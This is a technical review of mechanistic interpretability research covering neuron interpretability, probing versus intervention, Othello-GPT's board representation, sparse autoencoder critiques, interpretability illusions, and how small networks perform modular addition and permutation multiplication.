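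According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero by solving puzzles instead of reading explanations. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the moves. It is difficult to judge how fully they understood them.

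Readers of Smith's essay mostly agreed with him, but one asked how an experiment could distinguish a network that does not compute with directions from one whose directions mean nothing to people. Smith answered that a structure that had a clear function in the algorithm but could not be described as operations on features would count against the hypothesis. Another reader suggested measuring how tacit a representation is by how hard the task is to learn. Smith objected that the same task can be implemented in several ways. A program can rank chess moves with an explicit rule, a search or a neural network, so whether it represents something tacitly depends on its algorithm, not on the function it computes.

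In a later review of the essay, Smith concluded that he had been too cautious and should have called the hypothesis wrong. He now thought the regress ruled out any version in which every feature has a human meaning. He added that the field had moved away from the hypothesis and that sparse autoencoders remained useful for exploration and debugging. He advised studying what functions do in order to understand representations, rather than the reverse. Olah's argument still explains why this advice is hard to follow strictly, because without some provisional variables there is very little whose functions can be studied.

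### Neurons with one main job

The case for readable nodes got much stronger in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the neurons themselves are mostly understandable and that researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because of a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the original case for superposition.

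Cammarata withdrew two of its best-known examples. The first is the car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to be stored across dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination. The second is the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks that it detects a V shape that the two have in common. The second correction gives a better description of what the neuron responds to, while the first came from asking what the rest of the network does with the neurons.

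Cammarata also retrained the image classifier with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. This counts against the idea that the neurons were hard to interpret because the network had too few of them. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different types of car, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

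Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. He examined Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He stresses that the figures depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. He gives the example of a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* but also seemed to have unrelated jobs. It was often active because the next word was going to be "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

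In the more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%.

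They then traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons used it. They call this a subcircuit, and they grouped a neuron's subcircuits into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these in several ways:

- Given a description, a model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
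- When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage.
- Using the description, a model wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The modes do more than label states, because they group activations by what causes them and what uses them. Two activations on similar texts can belong to different modes, and activations on unrelated-looking texts can share one. The modes therefore partly answer our second and third questions, one neuron at a time. But the tests of the descriptions mainly concern the first question. Even the test with replaced activations only requires the description to predict the neuron's value. The rest of the network then processes that value with its original weights, so the researchers don't need to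 know how the network uses it. The first test is also fairly easy, since a description as broad as "American geography" might separate texts about Colorado from random ones.

### How other researchers replied

Newsroom America's article also collects early reactions to Cammarata's essay, again from *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The companion paper answers Potts's criticism but does less to answer Hilton's, because a good description of every neuron would still leave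 most of the interactions between them unexplained.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, looked at how large these combinations are. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep active on every token if its loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. Larger models in a family could manage with a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token still rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire figure was also somewhat flattering, because it left out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

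Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would involve about 286,000 of them. Nobody could follow that without a shorter description of how the neurons work together. The number is high partly because the test requires the model to stay nearly as good at predicting text in general. A single behaviour may need far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai acknowledges earlier work at Transluce, a research organisation, that found small, accurate circuits made of neurons. The study doesn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate, because it counted neurons and didn't label them. A labelling study is planned.

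testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different problem. How well a description works depends on the texts used to test it, and interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected. The post therefore asks for tests on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and on random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should help us predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. The label "Colorado" on a neuron that is active in a text about Colorado adds little by this standard, because we can already see what the text is about. The connections of Anthropic's two "green" features did add something, since they led the researchers to a question on which Feature A would change the answer.

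## Information a state contains and information the network uses

In the absolute-value network, the first hidden activation minus the second equals x, so a probe can recover the sign of x without error. But the network doesn't use the sign, because its output is the sum of the two activations. We can check this by swapping them. At x = 3, the hidden activations change from (3, 0) to (0, 3), and the probe now classifies the input as negative, but the output is still 3.

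Information is *decodable* from an activation if some probe can predict it accurately from that activation. The network *uses* the information if changing the part of the activation that carries it changes what later layers compute. A successful probe shows only that the information is decodable, because the later layers play no part in training or scoring the probe. We have to intervene on the activation to find out whether the network uses the information.

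### Probing untrained networks

A transformer with random weights still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe can often unscramble it. To measure how much of a probe's success this might explain, Méloux and colleagues trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model did much better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. For identifying parts of speech, the probes on the trained model did better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

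They also examined evidence that language models contain a map of the world, using probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations on their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, before any layer processed them. Layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%, and trained layers did somewhat better than random ones. The trained layers therefore contributed something, but much of the map was already in the embeddings.

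Méloux et al. recommend routinely making this comparison with random networks and counting only the margin over them as evidence of what the trained layers compute. A layer without such a margin may still contain the information, which may have come through from the input. Even when the margin is large, later layers may not use the information.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known study to test for both decoding and use involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

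In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model had to predict the next square. It was given no description of the board, the colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. The model had not simply memorised games, because a version trained without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of 0.02%.

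The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up the activations with fixed coefficients, misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, only slightly better than the 27–29% for an untrained network. But a probe with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the untrained network.

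To test whether the model used this information, they picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as a different colour. They repeated the edit at each of the following layers, because those layers could otherwise restore the original information from unedited activations. If the model used the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. Across 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average error count from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

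Li and colleagues trained a second network on championship games, in which people were trying to win. Like the first network, which was trained on random games, it contained the board, but it used the board differently. The researchers changed one square at a time in each network to see which squares affected a predicted move. In the first network, these were nearly always the squares that made the move legal, while in the second, many other squares mattered too.

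Li's team had concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe was enough if it classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Its accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75% for a linear probe on black and white. Working out whether a disc is black requires combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is. The hidden layer in the earlier probe could do this, so part of the computation took place in the probe.

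The new description also made interventions simpler. Nanda et al. changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. However, the older edits, based on black and white, had done almost as well. So a successful intervention can show that a network uses some information without showing how the network represents it.

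### How does the model compute the board?

By 2023, researchers could read the board from Othello-GPT's activations and rewrite it, but they didn't know how the model computed it. A person would update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this for a whole game, because it would need a layer for each of up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed for the current and earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is complete only in a late layer, the early layers can't use it when they process move 21. Othello-GPT therefore arrives at the same boards as an ordinary Othello program, but by a different transition rule.

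Part of this rule is simple, because the model can identify the empty squares from the list of moves alone. A square is empty until somebody plays on it and never becomes empty again. Nanda et al. found that attention heads in the first layer pass this information along. After these heads had run, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

It is harder to explain how the model works out whose disc is on each square. In a 2024 interim report, Lin and colleagues argued that it combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in the second layer follows a rule like "if somebody has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as 'theirs'". This rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may hold a disc that isn't "theirs", and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The researchers also found that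 for about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns that make a particular move legal, some neuron in layers 4 to 6 recognised the pattern almost perfectly. Still, they couldn't rule out that the model also uses a single, more compact algorithm.

Later work supports part of this account. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree that uses at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Outside the middle of the board, this reduced a move's probability by an average of 0.062 when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. So the model uses these rules, but it must also have other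 ways of predicting these moves. The paper also cites Maar's work on circuits that carry changes of colour from one move to later ones, which don't fit into rules of this kind.

Nanda's team had already found signs that the model used more than one method. In the second half of the game, it often determined the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Yet edits to the model's board representation still worked in the endgame, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model still used the board there, though apparently not exclusively.

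The finding that these models contain the board has held up well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), interpretability researchers now largely agree that "world model" means an internal representation from which we can reconstruct the state of the process that generated the data. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a world model predicts how the state will change. By the interpretability definition, Othello-GPT clearly has a world model, though researchers still understand only part of how it updates the board.

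### Patterns in the data and variables in the model

Researchers usually don't know in advance what to look for in a language model, as they did from the rules of Othello, so they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to search for features. In January 2025, a group at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this search may be doomed if it treats each layer's activations in isolation.

Their argument starts from the fact that activations are transformed inputs. They therefore inherit statistical patterns from the data, whether or not the network uses them. A method that looks for the most economical description of the activations will find these patterns, which the group calls features of the activations. Researchers actually want features of the model, the variables that make the network's own computation as simple as possible to describe. The group gave four examples of how the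 two can differ:

- A network treats its two inputs as independent, but in the data they always lie on a complicated curve. The curve shows up in the activations and looks important, although the network makes no use of it.
- The activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE might divide it into 500 short segments, while the later layers work with 100 directions that follow the curve closely only where precision matters.
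- Later layers read colour and shape separately, as in Lewis Smith's example. An SAE still prefers combinations such as "red square", because it then needs only one active feature per object instead of two.
- Ten hidden neurons together approximate x². The output depends on only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, but nothing in the activations distinguishes this direction from the rest.

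The absolute-value network is a small version of the last example. Its output depends only on the sum of the two hidden activations, but their difference is just as easy to find. The problem gets worse in a large layer. The group imagined a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons. An SAE might find many directions that seem to make sense because each is active mostly on one task, but later layers might use very few of them.

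The group concluded that, before choosing the features, researchers need some information about how the network uses its activations. That information could come from several layers at once or from the weights. The group was working on a way to decompose the weights directly.

Several readers thought the argument went too far, and one suggested changing a feature to see whether the output changes. The response was that this test provides some evidence, but that it was unclear how it would distinguish the variable the model actually uses from a direction that is merely similar. In the Othello experiments, for example, edits worked with both descriptions of the discs.

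Another reader argued that features can be useful even if the network divides things up differently. For example, we can find the effect of "red" by looking at the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together. The authors answered that we could say the same of individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly. If we have to work out the model's variables from its later layers anyway, they said, the SAE hasn't identified them. The reader replied that neurons don't describe in human terms what the model represents, and that knowing it represents redness and squares would be a big step, even without knowing exactly how.

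A third objection was that transcoders, which the authors had called a step in the right direction, have some of the same problems. If a layer only rotates the data, a transcoder can still pick up patterns that the network doesn't use, because those patterns are present both before and after the layer. The authors agreed, and also accepted that their examples don't prove that studying activations is hopeless.

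The answer depends partly on what we want the features for. If we want a vocabulary for describing what a model represents, "red square" may be good enough, but to write a short transition rule we need the variables that the later layers use.

### When interventions mislead

Interventions can also miss information that a network uses. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Setting just one of the nodes to 0 never changes the output, because the other still has a copy of the input. Ablating either node alone would therefore suggest that it is unimportant. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which reveals the connection between them.

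An intervention can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change only one direction v in a component's activations. If this direction has the value p_A on run A and p_B on run B, patching from A into B gives

h_patched = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

where h_B is the original activation on run B and v has length 1. They illustrated the problem with a network that has three hidden activations, h = (x, 0, x), and the output 2h₂ + h₃. The output therefore always equals x. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

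| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first activation, h₁, varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second, h₂, is connected to the output but dormant, because it is 0 on every input. A direction that combines them gets its variation from h₁ and its effect from h₂. If we judged only by the output, we might conclude that the network stores x in that direction, although h₂ has no effect in any normal run.

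Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They gave it unfinished sentences that first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to somebody. The next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information that identifies the name later heads should ignore, partly by its position, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov's team used optimisation to search this MLP for a direction that would switch the position of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the *whole* MLP made the preference slightly stronger.

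Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that the MLP's output weights ignore. When the researchers removed this part, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They then searched the residual stream, where the earlier research suggested the information should be. Patching the direction they found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. When they removed a similar part from this direction, the reduction was still 127.5%. This comparison is good evidence that only the first direction was misleading.

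In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had helped develop the optimisation method, disagreed that these were illusions. Their first objection was that the test also rejects good directions. Even the direction h₃ in the small network has a part that does not affect the output. When they removed that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8.

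This result depends on whether we rescale the direction after removing part of it. The removal makes the direction shorter, and rescaling it to length 1 makes the output 5 again. But rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The small network shows how the problem arises, but it is too simple to show whether the test can detect it.

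The second objection was that patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regarded this as a failure to find anything, rather than a convincing but false result. Makelov et al. had argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the prediction. When Wu's team repeated the search, they got about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. The two groups therefore agreed on where the model keeps the information, but disagreed on whether the method had been misleading.

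Wu et al. also criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may not work for other facts. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper, which says that the effect seems to be strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Testing a direction on new examples should therefore catch some of these cases. But the MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect on examples not used in the search, so the researchers also needed to know which parts of the direction could affect the next layer.

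## The same states under different algorithms: modular addition and group multiplication

Nobody has written out Othello-GPT's full rule for updating the board, because the network is too complicated. Researchers have got further with small networks trained on a single arithmetic operation, because they can run these networks on every possible input and study every weight. In the best-known cases, they soon agreed on what the first nodes represent but disagreed about what the network does next.

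The most popular task is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock works this way with a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network receives each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. But after training, the embeddings often lie on circles. For a modulus p, the number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. If p = 12 and k = 1, then w is 30° and the numbers go round the circle in order. If k = 5, each number is 150° from the one before. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies that found such circles.

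We could therefore label a node in one of these networks "horizontal position of a on the circle", and the label would be correct for every input. But there are at least two ways to compute the sum from these positions.

### The clock and the pizza

One way is to add the angles. The network has only the coordinates of the two points, but the trigonometric identities turn these into the coordinates of the sum:

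cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The network then scores each candidate answer c by comparing this point with the point for c:

cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others, if no two numbers share a point on the circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. It has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, which a ReLU neuron can't do directly. An attention head can do something similar, because it multiplies the information it copies by attention weights that also depend on the input.

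The other way, which they call the pizza algorithm, starts by averaging the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2)

The average is at the angle w(a+b)/2, half the angle we want. Its signed distance from the centre is cos(w(a−b)/2), and a negative distance puts it on the opposite side. The averages of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

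The network still has to double the angle, and absolute values are enough for that. For a point at angle t and distance 1 from the centre, the horizontal coordinate without its sign minus the vertical one without its sign is |cos t| − |sin t|, which is close to cos 2t. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives roughly sin 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as in the small network described earlier. Comparing the result with the point for c gives the score

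|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The table shows both algorithms for two sums modulo 12, with a single circle of frequency 1.

| | 5 + 9 | 1 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the two numbers | 150° and 270° | 30° and 210° |
| Clock: angle of the sum | 60° | 240° |
| Clock: score of the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza: average of the two points | 0.5 from the centre, at 210° | the centre |
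| Pizza: score of the right answer | 0.5 | 0 |

For 5 + 9, the clock gets 60°, which is the position of 2. The pizza gets 210°, which doubles to 420°, the same as 60°. Both give 2 the highest score. But 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the zero vector and the pizza gives every answer a score of 0. It has the same problem with 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, although the three sums have different answers. The clock correctly gives 8 the highest score for 1 + 7.

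We can test for this difference by comparing the right answer's score across pairs of numbers. In a clock, the score is the same for every pair, while in a pizza it falls as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. A second test is to move one of the two input points slightly and measure how the score of some answer changes. A pizza uses only the average of the two points, so moving a's point has the same effect as moving b's point by the same amount. In a clock, the two effects usually differ, because the effect of moving a's point depends on where b's point is. These small movements take the points to positions that no number has, much like the patch that distinguished the two versions of the absolute-value network.

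### What researchers found in trained networks

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

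The trained network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Some wrong answers are close to the right one on any single circle and score almost as well. When the network adds the scores from several circles, they reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and his co-authors concluded that the network used the trigonometric identities. A weighted sum of the five terms cos w(a+b−c) explained 95% of the variation in its scores. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained most of the neuron's behaviour. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Knowing the five frequencies also let the researchers re-examine the training run. The part of the network that used these frequencies had formed well before accuracy on new pairs jumped, and the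 jump came while the network was losing its memorised answers.

This is strong evidence that the network computed with circles and combined the two numbers into a + b, but weaker evidence about how it combined them. The researchers could read cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b) from the MLP's activations, but the pizza algorithm also produces these quantities, multiplied by the extra factor, after it takes absolute values. Labeling this later node correctly therefore wouldn't show how the previous step computed it.

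Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that added modulo 59. One had standard attention. In the other, they fixed the attention pattern so that each position received the same amount from both numbers, leaving only the MLP to combine them nonlinearly. Both networks arranged their embeddings in circles. The researchers measured how similar the effects of moving the two input points were, with 1 meaning identical. They also measured "distance irrelevance", which is close to 0 if the right answer's score depends mainly on the distance between the numbers.

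| | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two effects | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The network with fixed attention behaved as the pizza algorithm predicts. When the researchers kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Its accuracy with that one circle was 32.8%, and it failed on pairs of numbers that were nearly opposite each other (no two are exactly opposite, because 59 is odd). Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another, so extra circles correct many of these errors.

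The network had also learned a more specific remedy, a second set of circles with twice the frequency. In the modulo 12 example, doubling the frequency puts both 1 and 7 at 60°, so their average is no longer zero. The output weights then favour the opposite angle, 240°, which is the position of 8 on the original circle. The researchers call these extra circles "accompanying pizzas", and the network got every sum right with them.

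"The Clock and the Pizza" also traces the weights of a related network without attention. One of the network's circles used 44 hidden neurons, and the weighted sum of their outputs closely matched the cosine of twice the averaged point's angle. This supports the pizza account more directly than the scores do, because it shows how the network doubles the angle.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with a mixture of fixed and standard attention. Networks with little standard attention usually learned the pizza algorithm and those with a lot usually learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more standard attention to learn the clock. Some networks appeared to use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest, and one wide network with fully standard attention was a pizza by both measures.

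Many other networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks in these experiments had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these for later work.

### Are they the same algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping groups, argue that the contrast between clocks and pizzas is misleading. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all these networks follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us find a sum modulo 12 from its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4. For 5 + 9, both remainders are 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 with these remainders is 2.

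A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way. But a neuron with a wave of one frequency is active when the answer is in a group of neighbouring numbers on that frequency's circle. The researchers call these groups approximate cosets. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and only the right answer fits them all well. The researchers proved that a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew at about this rate.

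They tested the idea on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. Replacing the neurons with such waves left accuracy at 100% in most settings they tried. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account of two-layer networks, in which neurons with different frequencies each produce a biased output and a majority vote over these outputs gives the correct answer.

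This proposal is consistent with the derivation of the clock and the pizza. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that different circuits can fill in, and compare it to a graph search method that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. The clock and the pizza are the same algorithm by this standard but different algorithms by Gurevich's stricter one, because their intermediate states and transition rules differ. The template is useful for describing what many networks have in common, but we can't tell from it whether a network with one circle can answer 1 + 7.

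In the second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had trained and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons, grouped by frequency. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs would depend only on a + b, and the 3,481 pairs (a, b) would form a circle. In both networks the pairs filled a disc, as averages of two points on a circle do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

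They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. In networks with fixed or standard attention, the two numbers were usually equal or nearly equal, as expected if the neurons work on the average of the two points. By a statistical measure, the distance between the results for these two designs was less than a fifth of the distance from either to the results for a network that received the two embeddings side by side. That network kept the two angles separate in its first layer.

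There is good evidence that standard attention first produces something close to an average, but less complete evidence that the two designs use the same rule. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the test of moving the input points, the designs still differed considerably, although the ranges overlapped and the test couldn't classify every network. They also found that some neurons in the networks with standard attention receive an additional term that depends on a + b, so attention carries out part of the multiplication. They describe all four designs as ways of turning a pair of angles into the angle of their sum. Any network that adds correctly on a circle does this, so the description by itself specifies the function and not the algorithm.

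The example of the clock and the pizza therefore needs to be stated more carefully than it was in 2023. Two rules can start from the same circles and differ on 1 + 7. Some trained networks are clearly close to pizzas, but researchers dispute whether any of them is a pure clock. Later papers have not settled on one account. Barez and colleagues still describe the algorithm in terms of trigonometric identities, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) says that Nanda's network runs the clock. In each round of this debate, researchers agreed that the embeddings formed circles. Their new evidence came from activations further into the network, its scores, its weights and experiments that moved the input points.

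Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see different kinds of states in networks that have the same kind. Earlier work had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once, unlike those trained on addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced the difference to the order in which the earlier researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, we can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵ = 5. When we list the numbers by their exponents, multiplication becomes addition and the network's few frequencies become visible.

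### Multiplying permutations

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each combination. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Multiplying two of these permutations means carrying out one and then the other, and the order matters. Two research teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, to multiply permutations in S₅ and came to different conclusions about how it works.

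*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the network using matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each element x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). In this account, the embeddings contain the matrices for x and y, and the hidden layer multiplies them. The network then scores each candidate answer z by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z. This sum is largest when z is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos w(a+b−c), so the clock is a special case.

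In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One assigns each permutation 1 or −1, depending on whether it consists of an even or odd number of swaps, and the other assigns it a 4 × 4 matrix. When the researchers kept only this part of the scores, the loss fell by 70%. Networks trained from other random starting points often used different representations, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the question of which ones training selects as an open problem.

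Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found that neurons responded to sets of permutations called cosets. One coset contains every permutation that moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose two permutations are multiplied, and the one that acts first moves the object in place 5 to place i, while the other moves the object in place j to place 1. Their product is in the coset exactly when i = j, so a neuron can detect membership by comparing i and j.

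| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first permutation, by i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of the second permutation, by j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two contributions cancel exactly when i = j. As in the absolute-value network, a second neuron with the signs reversed responds when the sum is negative. Any activity in the pair then counts against answers that move the object from place 5 to place 1. The 25 combinations of starting place and final place together identify the permutation.

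Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions and concluded that it was right and that Chughtai's team had misread the same model. They also noted how hard it was to be confident in any interpretation, even for such a simple and well-understood task.

### Testing the accounts with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai's account doesn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply two matrices. In Stander's account, many sets of weights would make the contributions cancel in the right cases, but some of those sets would give poor results in the other cases.

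The missing piece was a set of vectors. For the 4 × 4 matrices of S₅, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions that the matrices only swap among themselves, just as the permutations rearrange five objects. The network has a neuron for each pair of these vectors, b and b′, with the activation

ReLU(b · ρ(x)v − v · ρ(y)b′)

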